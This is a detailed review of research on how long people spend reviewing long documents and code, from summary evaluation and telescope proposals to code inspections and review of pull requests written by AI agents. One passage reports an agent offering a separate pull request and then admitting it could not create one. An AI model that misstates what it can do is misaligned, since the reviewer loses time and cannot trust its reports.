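Long documents take substantial time just to read. In *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), people judged summaries of documents that averaged about 5,000 words. A judge read the document and three summaries of it, at 20%, 10% and 5% of its length, or about 6,750 words in total. The judge rated each summary on four aspects and gave it an overall score. The judge also decided whether each summary contained the answer to each of 13 to 15 questions about the document, which added around 40 decisions.

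Reading all of this once takes 28 minutes at Brysbaert's average rate. It would take 54 minutes at the 125 words a minute that Costa-jussà and colleagues assume for native speakers with secondary education. Three people judged every set of summaries, so each set needed at least 85 person-minutes of reading, or 162 at the slower rate, before anyone gave a score.

They also doubt that people can concentrate for this long. Based on older research about note-taking and lectures, they estimate that mental load peaks at around 2,500 words, and they expect reading quality to decline after that. If they are right, the second half of a 5,000-word report gets a worse review than the first. But they didn't test this on their own judges, and the 2,500-word limit depends on the slow reading rate. They tried to make the work easier by showing judges which paragraph of the document each part of a summary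 corresponded to.

People stop reading from beginning to end when a document is as long as a book. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions about documents with a median length of 54,000 words. An average reader would take three hours and 47 minutes to read a document of that length once. The 24 experts who tried the questions could search the files, and after 15 minutes they could answer "I don't know". In that time, an average reader gets through about 3,600 words, or 7% of the median document.

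The experts answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. They chose "I don't know" for only 8% of the questions. The online platform recorded how long they spent on each question.

| Material | Median length in words | Median time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal document | 15,000 | 13.1 min | 53% |
| Government report | 20,000 | 9.5 min | 50% |
| Financial report | 49,000 | 9.0 min | 59% |
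| Novel (general questions) | 72,000 | 8.5 min | 47% |
| Several academic papers or textbooks | 27,000 | 6.1 min | 22% |
| Several financial reports | 129,000 | 7.0 min | 40% |

The times depended little on document length, because the experts were looking for one answer and could search for it. They took longest on legal documents, which were among the shortest.

Participants spent less time on questions that drew on several documents than on questions about a single one (a median of 6.1 minutes against 8.9), and were correct less often (36% against 55%). On sets of academic papers and textbooks, they did slightly worse than guessing. Apparently they often stopped because they had found something that looked like the answer. A reviewer who checks a long report by searching for key terms could make the same mistake.

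The way Bai and colleagues selected questions exaggerates this pattern. They sent a question back for revision as too easy if an expert answered it correctly within three minutes, but could keep it if the expert answered wrongly in that time. The final set therefore includes quick wrong answers but no quick correct ones, which lowers the accuracy and makes speed look more harmful than it is. The experts also earned a flat 25 yuan per item, however long they spent on it.

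These are times for experts to answer one question with four possible answers, not to review a whole document. A reviewer also has to work out which questions to ask. The figures are more useful as a warning about spot checks. Even with a precise question and a search tool, an educated reader could spend up to 15 minutes on a single point in a book-length document and still get it wrong almost half the time.

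### Student reports and telescope proposals

Teachers and scientists routinely review long documents, but the available times are rougher. Becattini, Caselli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CAPRA* that a thorough review of a student report on software design takes 30 to 45 minutes, but they did not measure this. The reports in their course ran from 10 to 70 pages.

An instructor who spends half an hour on a 10-page report spends three minutes a page. If a 70-page report takes 45 minutes, the instructor spends 39 seconds a page. At an assumed 400 words a page, reading all 70 pages would take almost two hours. The reports contain many diagrams, which may have fewer words, but the instructor still has to compare them with the text. Either the longest reports take more than 45 minutes, or instructors don't read all of them closely.

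Becattini and colleagues use the estimate of 30 to 45 minutes per report to calculate how much time their AI feedback tool saves. The tool takes slightly over four minutes per report, so they describe it as 7.2 to 10.8 times faster than an instructor. This comparison excludes the time an instructor would need to check the tool's feedback. Two of the researchers reviewed the feedback on ten reports, and both accepted the list of problems as real and free of serious omissions for only five.

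The human reviewers also missed problems. In one student report, the description of how guests buy tickets included a rule that makes sense only for event staff. The tool flagged the contradiction, which the human reader had overlooked in a long specification.

The best evidence on professional review comes from astronomy. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at the European Southern Observatory, which receives about 900 requests for telescope time every half-year. In the experiment, 172 astronomers who had submitted a proposal volunteered to review up to eight proposals by others. They had 17 days to score all their assigned proposals and write a comment on each, and 167 of them finished.

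A questionnaire then asked reviewers how long they had spent on each proposal on average, including the comment. Nobody chose less than 15 minutes, 41 people chose 15 to 30 minutes, 62 chose 30 to 45 and 44 chose more than 45. (These add up to 147, although the paper reports 140 completed questionnaires.) The median reviewer spent between 30 and 45 minutes per proposal. At that rate, eight reviewers would spend roughly four to six person-hours on one proposal. The answers can't give a precise mean because reviewers relied on memory and chose from broad bands, the highest of which had no upper limit.

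In the same questionnaire, 69 reviewers said they had spent less time on proposals in their own field, 62 said about the same and 15 said more. This fits METR's repository experiment, in which maintainers scored solutions faster than outside contractors did. Expertise tends to save time when the task stays the same, but researchers who hire experts usually give them a more demanding task, which helps explain why the experts in the question-answering studies were so slow.

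Specialists spent less time on their reviews, but the reviews did not seem to be worse. When applicants rated the comments on their own proposals, they very rarely found an expert's comment unhelpful and rarely found a non-expert's comment very helpful. Seventy-five reviewers said they had struggled with proposals outside their field and might not always have been fair, and another 16 feared they might have given an unfair evaluation.

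Reviewers still disagreed a great deal after spending half an hour or more per proposal. If one reviewer ranked a proposal in the top quarter, a second reviewer did so 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Comparing the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers raised the figure to about 40%. At the median pace, this modest gain took at least an extra hour of reviewing per proposal.

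The observatory's regular committee was about as consistent as the volunteers when its members first scored proposals individually, before discussing them. Committee members typically had more than 70 proposals each, compared with eight in the experiment. At 30 to 45 minutes per proposal, 70 would take 35 to 52 hours. Committee members probably worked faster than that, which would mean the volunteers spent more time on each proposal without being more consistent. But committee members are also more senior on average, and their experience may have compensated for spending less time.

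## Code inspection: lines per hour and defects found

Few of the studies that timed people judging answers and proposals could measure how many errors the reviewers missed. Software engineers have had better data since the 1970s, because many defects (errors in the code) missed in review turn up later in testing or use. Dividing the number of defects found in review by the total found at all stages gives an estimate of the share the review caught.

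Most of the older figures come from inspection, a formal kind of review. Each reviewer first studies the code alone, then the reviewers meet to go through it together, and the author fixes the defects they found.

### Fagan's procedure

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper arguing that AI coding agents supersede human inspection, traces formal code review to a procedure from IBM. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), recommended a team of about four, led by a trained moderator. Each member prepares alone at about 125 lines an hour, not counting comments. In the meeting, one member paraphrases the code at about 150 lines an hour while the others look for errors. The team may not work out solutions during the meeting. The author then spends about 16 hours per 1,000 lines on repairs, and the team inspects everything again if more than 5%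 of the material has changed.

Each person both prepares for the meeting and attends it, so the two times add up. For 1,000 lines, each person spends eight hours preparing and six hours 40 minutes in meetings, a combined pace of 68 lines an hour. A team of four spends about 59 person-hours before any repairs.

Fagan limited meetings to two hours, with at most two a day, because teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else. At 150 lines an hour, a two-hour meeting covers 300 lines.

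The rates were for operating-system code, and Fagan called them conservative. On a business application at the insurer Aetna, reviewers covered 709 lines an hour when preparing and 539 in meetings. Design and code inspections together still caught 82% of the errors known after six months of use, compared with about two thirds of reported errors in one systems programming project. The application code was probably easier to follow, so a suitable rate may depend on the program.

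Later advice for code stayed close to Fagan's. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) advises 100 to 200 lines an hour, based on common practice. For documents, *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives the best rate as about one 300-word page an hour. At that rate, a 5,000-word report would take almost 17 hours, compared with ten at the pace of Malaviya's experts.

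Actual inspections are often faster. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports a rate of about 630 lines an hour. The rate was this high partly because the count included blank lines and comments and partly because inspectors used checklists to focus on particular parts of the code.

### What a slower pace finds

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* also collects older results on speed, including Russell's from 1991, which appear in the first two columns below. The other columns are calculated from those two.

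| Lines per hour | Share of lines with an error found | Errors found per hour | Hours for 1,000 lines | Errors found in 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 | 6.7 | 37 |
| 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 8 |

The slowest inspections found more than four times as many errors per line as the fastest, but about the same number per hour. Apparently inspectors found errors as quickly in the extra hours as in the first ones, which can continue only while plenty of errors remain. Figures from Basili and Perricone in the same collection are less regular, with 0.8 errors an hour at 50 lines an hour, 1.8 at 150 and 1.2 at 200.

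*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that developers at one organisation caught 14% of the defects when they reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour. Colleagues then inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour and caught 68%. The colleagues also had fresh eyes, so their slower pace may explain only part of the difference.

Skill is another possible explanation. If better programmers happen to review slowly, slow reviews will look effective even if pace makes no difference. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested this with course data from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log their own time and defects. The programmers also review their own designs and code, much as an inspector does when preparing alone. The two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs.

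Kemerer and Paulk used regression to estimate how the share of defects removed in review varied with review rate, controlling for developer ability and other features of the process. They also fitted mixed models, which can give each programmer a separate baseline. This matters because several programs by the same person are not independent evidence. Review rate remained a significant factor. Reviews at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

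Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, found that programmers' ability affected the quality of their software but their years of experience did not, so it was important to control for ability and not only experience. He also found that people often reviewed faster than recommended even when they never skipped a review.

This is the best evidence that pace itself matters, but nobody assigned review speeds at random, so a programmer who slows down on a particular program may also differ that day in ways the regression can't control for. The shares of defects found are upper limits, because the total leaves out defects that never surfaced. A programmer reviewing their own code also already knows what it is meant to do, whereas someone reviewing a colleague's or an AI system's code has to work that out first.

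*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from these courses, reports that design review caught 53% of design defects.

### The Cisco study

The review limits that developers quote most often, no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time for no more than 60 to 90 minutes, come from a study at Cisco. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, 50 developers of Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software reviewed every change over ten months, completing 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines in total. They held no meetings. Reviewers commented in a web tool, which recorded the person-hours they spent. The article recommends reviewing fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour and expecting to find about 15 defects an hour.

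Smart Bear made the tool, Code Collaborator, and also analysed the data and published the results. The company had an interest in showing that lightweight review works. It claimed that reviewers using the tool found defects seven times faster than in traditional inspections, but no team at Cisco did traditional inspections for comparison.

Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* goes through the full chapter behind the article. The tool's defect records were unreliable, so the analysts picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of the reviews found none, so the defect findings rest on about 117 of the study's 2,500 reviews.

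This also weakens the case for the speed limit. Of the reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, 87% found fewer defects per line than average, but so did at least 61% of all the sampled reviews, because they found no defects.

The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, so some reviews must have been very large. The article calculates its one-hour limit by dividing the 400-line maximum by a rate of 400 lines an hour. It also cites other studies in support, and the full chapter reports a sharp drop after about an hour.

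In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, who then found very few defects. Smart Bear concluded that authors catch their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspects that the notes lead reviewers to accept the author's view. The low defect count fits either explanation, because reviewers find few defects both when the code is clean and when they review it inattentively.

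### Fewer defects per line without tired reviewers

The study's central chart plots defect density (defects found per 1,000 lines) against the size of the review. Density falls steeply above 200 lines, and SmartBear describes it in a white paper as "almost zero after 400". AgileConnection's article concludes that reviewers become less effective when they have more code to review.

But the same curve can appear even when reviewers are as effective on large changes as on small ones. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour until none are left. The table compares spending 20 minutes on every change with reading at a fixed 300 lines an hour.

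| Lines | Defects found in 20 minutes | Per 1,000 lines | Minutes at 300 lines an hour | Defects found | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 200 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 400 | 5 | 12.5 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 800 | 5 | 6.3 | 160 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 3.1 | 320 | 80 | 50 |

Defect density equals defects found per hour times hours spent, divided by lines reviewed. If every change gets 20 minutes, doubling the lines halves the density, even if the reviewer never tires and keeps finding defects at the same hourly rate. A change 16 times as long therefore has one sixteenth the density. If review time grows in proportion to length, density stays the same.

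The remedy depends on the explanation. A tired reviewer needs smaller changes or a break, while one who spends 20 minutes on every change, whatever its size, needs more time. Splitting a change into four helps the second reviewer only if each part gets its own 20 minutes.

Very small changes distort the chart further. One defect in a 20-line change is 50 defects per 1,000 lines, so a change of that size has a density of either zero or at least 50. The highest points will therefore tend to be on the left of the chart even if the code is equally good throughout.

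It is unclear how much of this happened at Cisco. According to Conley, the chapter found no relation between the size of a change and the lines reviewed per hour, which would mean that large changes did get proportionally more time. It also found a steady number of defects per hour. Together, these findings imply a flat density curve like the one in the last column, so they can't both hold exactly if density falls with size. The evidence for the steady hourly rate is that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour, which isn't strong evidence when most reviews found none.

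We can't distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of haste or arithmetic using the published summaries. The limit of 200 to 400 lines is a sensible working rule, but the chart doesn't show that reviewers' attention fails at that point.

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, reports a similar curve from 203 inspections of code and documents at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Teams found fewer defects per page when they had more pages to cover. The laboratory limited meetings to two hours, so a team with 20 pages could spend six minutes on each, while a team with 40 pages had three. This limit makes the arithmetic explanation more likely.

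### Effort, size and defects in one model

It is better to model time and size together, as Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) did in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, using 340 reviews at a Lucent Technologies site in Nuremberg. They modelled the number of defects instead of defect density, and noted that an earlier study had used size on both sides of its equation.

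In their model, size affects the number of defects found in two ways. A larger document may contain more defects, and reviewers may spend more time preparing for it, which helps them find more. The last three columns give the strength of each link, in standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the cause, with all quantities on a logarithmic scale.

| Reviewed | Reviews | Median size | Median person-hours, with meeting | Size → preparation | Preparation → defects | Size → defects directly |
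|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 145 | 24 pages | 7 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Designs | 94 | 22.5 pages | 6 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Code | 101 | 1,450 lines | 8 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.13 (not significant) |

In all three kinds of review, preparation time predicted the number of defects better than size did. Size was also a poor predictor of preparation time, explaining 8% of the variation for code, 3% for specifications and 24% for designs (the squared correlations).

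To convert the links to length elasticities, one would also need to know how widely sizes and preparation times varied. If both varied equally on the logarithmic scale, code twice as long would get about 22% more preparation time.

The direction of cause is an assumption of the model. Preparation may help reviewers find defects, but reviewers may also take longer to prepare when a document has many defects, because they have more to examine and write down. Preparation time is also summed over all reviewers, so a larger total can mean more people, but Laitenberger and colleagues still found the link to defects when they used preparation time per reviewer.

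They also report "ceiling effects", meaning that extra preparation brings smaller and smaller gains, although the curve they fitted flattens without ever reaching a ceiling.

The reviews in Nuremberg took roughly 5.5 person-hours per 1,000 lines (median effort divided by median size), less than a tenth of Fagan's 59.

### How many reviewers

Adding reviewers multiplies the person-minutes. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether it also increases the defects found, using 88 inspections over 18 months on a real compiler project at another part of Lucent. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of code, which averaged about 300 lines, and in some cases had two separate teams inspect it.

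Two reviewers found as many defects per line as four, while one found fewer. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two did not increase the defects found per line. The median effort was 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, or 6.6 for 300 lines. The median time from the request to the end of the meeting was 10.5 working days.

The result is puzzling because reviewers who prepared separately rarely found the same defects, so four should find more than two. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams dismissed more of the suspected defects in the meeting, possibly including real ones. Chance may also have contributed, since only 13 inspections used a single team of four.

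Only 13% of the issues reviewers noted while preparing were defects that affected how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and the rest mostly concerned style. Meetings had some value, since 30% of the defects found first came up there.

Who reviewed the code seems to have mattered more than how many people reviewed it. Course slides from the University of Maryland (2010) describe a follow-up model in which the code's function, its size and the presence of particular reviewers explained about half the variation in defects found. The number of reviewers and sessions explained about 2%.

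Other evidence favours larger teams. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on checking spreadsheets, cites Weller's analysis of more than 6,000 inspections, in which four-person teams found 29% to 108% more errors than three-person teams, depending on the pace. But this was not a randomised trial, and managers may well assign more people to code they expect to be bad.

### NASA's page rates

NASA's inspection standard (2013) suggests starting with at most 10 pages an hour for source code, 15 for plans and software requirements, and 20 for designs and tests. Kelly and colleagues describe a typical page at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as 38 lines, so 10 pages would be about 380 lines. NASA's rates are for the inspection meeting, and each inspector also prepares beforehand.

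Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested NASA's page-rate rule on records from several of its centres. Inspections that kept to the recommended rate found 13.8 defects on average, and the others found 6.5. The inspections that kept to the rate also took more effort and found fewer defects per hour. This fits diminishing returns better than it fits the steady hourly yield in Russell's figures.

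The advantage came entirely from older records. In inspections from 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1 defects, and the difference was not significant. An earlier version of the analysis had found a benefit in the newer data too, but some centres had entered person-hours instead of the length of the meeting. A two-hour meeting of five people appeared as ten hours, which made the inspection look five times slower than it was. The benefit disappeared once Shull and Seaman found and corrected this error. The 2013 standard nonetheless cites a later analysis as evidence that the rule holds on contemporary projects.

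The two-hour limit on meetings did no better in this test. The 36 inspections with longer meetings found 23.6 defects on average, compared with 7.1 for the rest. The inspections with longer meetings also found more defects per page, but fewer per hour. Some of the long meetings may have been several short ones added together, so the records don't show that people can concentrate for longer than two hours.

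### Hours for 100, 500 and 5,000 lines

The table applies the published rates to three sizes of change. The first three time columns are for one reviewer, and the last is for a whole team at the median effort in the experiment by Porter and colleagues.

| Lines | At 200 lines an hour | At 500 lines an hour | Fagan's preparation and meeting | Porter's median, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 min | 12 min | 1.5 h | 2.2 person-hours |
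| 500 | 2.5 h | 1 h | 7.3 h | 11 person-hours |
| 5,000 | 25 h | 10 h | 73 h | 110 person-hours |

Under Fagan's limit of two two-hour sessions a day, one person would need more than six working days to review 5,000 lines at 200 lines an hour, or two and a half days at 500 lines an hour.

These times assume a length elasticity of 1, because they apply the same rate to every size. The Nuremberg data suggest that people don't keep to a constant rate unless required to. A fixed rate probably also allows too little time for a small change in unfamiliar code, where most of the work is learning the surrounding code.

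The colleague in the opening example first read a 500-line change in 20 minutes, a pace of 1,500 lines an hour. According to AgileConnection's article, a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

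## Code review today, including changes written by AI

Code review has since become much lighter than Fagan's inspections. One or two colleagues read a change when it suits them and leave written comments, with no meeting or set reading pace. The review platform logs every step, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of reviews, but the logs contain very little about how long anyone spent reading.

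### What the platform records

On GitHub, the largest of these platforms, a developer opens a pull request containing the changed lines and a description. Automated tests run, and one or more colleagues are asked to review it. A reviewer sees the new lines next to the old ones, can comment on any line, and then approves the change or asks for corrections. The author replies and uploads new versions until a reviewer approves, and then someone merges the change.

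The platform gives each of these events a time stamp. Its public records don't show when a reviewer started or stopped reading, or whether they ran the code. The records look the same whether a reviewer reads for 40 minutes or only glances at the change before approving it without comment.

Researchers therefore build their measures from the time stamps. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) distinguishes the delay before the first feedback, the duration until the review ends, and the speed in lines per hour. Only the speed depends directly on reading time. The paper also cites a 2021 literature survey in which just four of 139 code review studies dealt with review time.

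Meta uses a narrower measure, "Time In Review", which counts only the time a change spends waiting for its reviewers, not the time the author spends making corrections. In the opening example, the colleague first responded after five hours and 20 minutes. If the correction arrived half an hour before the approval, Time In Review is five hours and 50 minutes of the 25 hours elapsed.

Companies set their targets in elapsed time too, which doesn't measure how long a reviewer spends reading. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) finds that expectations at Google, Meta and several other companies converge on about 24 hours, while the guidance for Linux contributors warns that a response may take more than a week in busy periods.

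### Minutes and hours at the companies

Google's median of four active minutes, with a 90th percentile of 48, remains the most useful figure for the time it takes to review a single change. The mean must be at least about 6.5 minutes, which is what it would be if every review took the shortest time the published percentiles allow. If the times are log-normal with that median and 90th percentile, the mean is about 26 minutes and the longest tenth of reviews takes up three quarters of all reviewing time.

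Most other figures give the hours per week spent on review. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites earlier studies of Google and of open-source projects and adds an estimate for one other company. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites a study of Microsoft, and *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey of engineers who write software for scientists.

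| Reviewers | Hours a week | Basis | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google developers | 3.2 | earlier case study | *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* |
| Microsoft developers | 4 | earlier study | *ReviewRanker* |
| Open-source developers | 5 or 6.4 | earlier studies | both of the above |
| Developers at one company | 5.2 to 10 | time that tasks spend in the "code review" state | *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* |
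| Research software engineers | up to 5 for 84% of them | survey | *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* |

The highest figures, 5.2 to 10 hours, come from project-management software. A task stays in the "code review" state while it waits for a reviewer, so these figures probably include waiting as well as active review time. The other estimates fall between about 3 and 6.5 hours, consistent with the median of 3 hours in the *Quo Vadis* survey.

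We can't work out the time per change from weekly hours without knowing how many changes a person reviews. Four hours a week is 48 minutes per change for someone who reviews five and 12 minutes for someone who reviews 20. In a survey of 88 core developers at Mozilla, which *ReviewRanker* also cites, more than half reviewed fewer than five patches a week and 4% reviewed more than 21.

Total review time is large even at the lower end. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that code review at Google takes thousands of developer-years per year, with tens of thousands of developers taking part every day. This is plausible, since 30,000 developers each spending 3.2 hours of a 40-hour week on review would add up to 2,400 developer-years per year, before counting the time authors spend answering comments.

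Meta's published experiments report percentage changes in eyeball time rather than minutes. Meta introduced the measure because it wanted to shorten the wait for reviews and feared that reviewers would then approve changes without reading them, which would reduce eyeball time.

The experiments show that code changes can spend less time waiting for review without reviewers spending less time reading them. A bot that sent reminders to the most likely reviewers of overdue changes cut average Time In Review by 7%. In one of the randomised trials in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), a different way of choosing reviewers cut it by 11.6% without reducing the time reviewers spent on the page.

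Adams and colleagues report that an automated system at Meta has since approved and merged more than 331,000 low-risk changes, some with no human review and others with human review afterwards. They say the median time these changes spend waiting for and undergoing review is 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. They also describe the median time to close as "over 330%" lower, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes take more than four times as long to close.

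Automation of this kind also raises the average time for the reviews that people still do, even if nobody reads more slowly. Suppose that nine of ten changes take two minutes each to review and the tenth takes 30, for a mean of 4.8 minutes. If software takes over six of the short reviews, the mean for the remaining four is nine minutes.

### Why size predicts comments better than waiting

There is only weak evidence that large changes take longer to merge than small ones. The dissertation *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity* found no evidence that reviewers accept and merge small changes faster. However, *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) lists small size among the features of reviews that finish sooner, along with a short queue, an experienced author, experienced reviewers and few earlier defects in the same files.

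The size of a change predicts how much discussion it receives much better than it predicts time to merge. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents and found a correlation of about 0.6 between the size of a change and the number of reviews and comments on it. The paper contrasts this with the weak correlations between size and time to merge in earlier work, and concludes that discussion and delay measure different things.

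The main reason is that elapsed time consists mostly of waiting. Suppose that reading time is exactly proportional to size, and that waiting time has nothing to do with size. The correlation between size and elapsed time is then

r = s_R / √(s_R² + s_W²)

where s_R is the standard deviation of reading time and s_W is that of waiting time. If reading times vary by 20 minutes and waiting times by eight hours, r is about 0.04. In this example, a change ten times as long really does take ten times as long to read, but the time stamps would hardly show it.

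How long a change waits also depends on the change itself. A reviewer may review a large, urgent fix at once and leave a ten-line cleanup for days. In Rahman, Alam and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents described deferring AI-written changes that lacked a clear purpose, evidence of testing, or a person responsible for them. Such changes can have very long elapsed times because nobody is reading them.

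Skimming weakens the link further, because size doesn't even predict active time if a reviewer gives every change the same 20 minutes.

Time in the queue affects the number of comments less, because a change gathers none while it sits untouched. A longer change also offers more places to comment. But the number of comments is only a rough guide to reading time. A correlation of 0.6 means that size accounts for only about 36% of the variation. Dao and colleagues' count also includes messages from bots, although leaving these out changed hardly any of their classifications of changes as costly or not.

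Part of the link between a change's size and the amount of discussion it gets may also come from differences between projects. Dao and colleagues tested how well size alone identifies the 20% of changes with the most discussion. Their score is the chance that a change from this group ranks above one from the rest, so guessing would give 0.5. Size was a much weaker predictor in projects whose habits the model had not learned. The score was 0.93 when they trained the model on earlier changes and tested it on later ones, but 0.65 when they tested it on repositories it had not seen.

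### Fewer human reviews, longer discussions, faster merges

Studies of AI-written changes seem to contradict each other. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 11.8% more rounds of discussion when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that AI-written changes were merged faster on average. The first result suggests that people neglect AI-written code, the second that they work harder on it, and the third that it is easy to review.

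All three can be true because they describe different sets of changes. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI-written changes, suppose developers merge 84 within minutes with no recorded human review, and people comment on the other 16 in discussions slightly longer than usual. The average time to merge is low because of the 84, while the average discussion length depends only on the 16.

The 84% consists of 61% with no recorded review and 23% that only AI agents reviewed. Duma and colleagues also compared AI-written and human-written changes within the same repositories, which is a better test of whether people neglect to review AI code than the 84% alone. The last row of the table is calculated from their totals.

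| Repositories | Author | Pull requests | No recorded human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| with both kinds of change in the data | AI agent | 9,616 | 69.9% |
| with both kinds of change in the data | human | 5,574 | 69.2% |
| all others | AI agent | 23,980 | 89.8% |

Within the same repositories, people took part in reviewing AI-written and human-written changes at nearly the same rate. The high overall figure comes from the other repositories, where nine in ten AI-written changes had no recorded human review. Perhaps many of these projects have only one active developer, or rarely use formal review for anything. Duma and colleagues didn't control for the size or complexity of the changes, so the similar rates could hide differences in either direction.

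*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI developers' own code, using repositories from 224 organisations. It counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. The typical review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a small number of very productive people. The rate was lowest for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

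People comment differently on changes written by AI. In Duma and colleagues' shared repositories, 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Even the comments classed as human review include short messages like "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), so a recorded review doesn't prove that someone read the code.

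The 11.8% in Zhong and colleagues' study comes from discussions attached to particular lines of code. They collected 278,790 of these from 300 open-source projects, but only 6,519 were discussions of an agent's code that a person started. The average discussion of human-written code had 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or about one extra comment in every five discussions.

That count includes the agent's own replies. An agent may reply to a comment that a human author would have handled without replying, which makes the discussion longer but takes little of the reviewer's time. Some of the extra comments do take time, though. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then admitted that it couldn't create one. The reviewer wished it had said so before making the offer.

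Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged AI-written changes with the same number of merged human-written ones from popular Python projects. Changes from all five agents merged faster on average than the human-written ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and small for both. A randomly chosen Codex change merged faster than a randomly chosen human-written one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

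This comparison excludes the time reviewers spent on rejected changes, which made up 23% of the 9,428 agent changes in the full data set. A faster merge also doesn't necessarily mean less work for reviewers. Copilot's changes drew more comments than human-written changes but merged sooner, perhaps because they touched fewer files and lines.

Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of agent pull requests merged within a minute of being opened, too fast for any review on the platform. Nearly all of these came from Codex, which had 43% of its pull requests merged this quickly, compared with 0.1% of Copilot's. The median pull request merged within a minute changed 68 lines, which would take about 20 minutes to review at 200 lines an hour. Either the developer read the code before opening the pull request, for example in the agent's own window, or nobody read it before the merge.

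None of these studies measured how many minutes people spent reading. As Duma and colleagues point out, a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a comment, so 84% is an upper limit on the share that no human reviewed. The studies also provide little evidence about how review works with the current agents, because the data on agent changes in all four repository studies from GitHub's wider open-source community end in 2025.

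### Do people look longer at AI-written code?

The most direct evidence comes from an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-two software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a label marked one or two passages as written by an AI tool, although people had written all the code. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

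The eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and the jumps between them. Participants spent up to 60% more time fixating on a passage when it had a label, and the effect was largest for more complex code. The jumps were about the same length with or without a label. Short jumps usually indicate close reading and long ones indicate scanning, so participants apparently spent longer on the labelled code without reading it more closely.

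The 60% increase was measured only on the marked passages, some of them a few lines long, and the extra attention there may have come at the expense of the rest of the file. It therefore doesn't show that reviewing a whole AI-written file takes 60% longer. The label also highlighted the passage and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used that prompt in their review, so some of the effect may come from having a prompt to check the code against. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them, so we don't know what the extra looking achieved.

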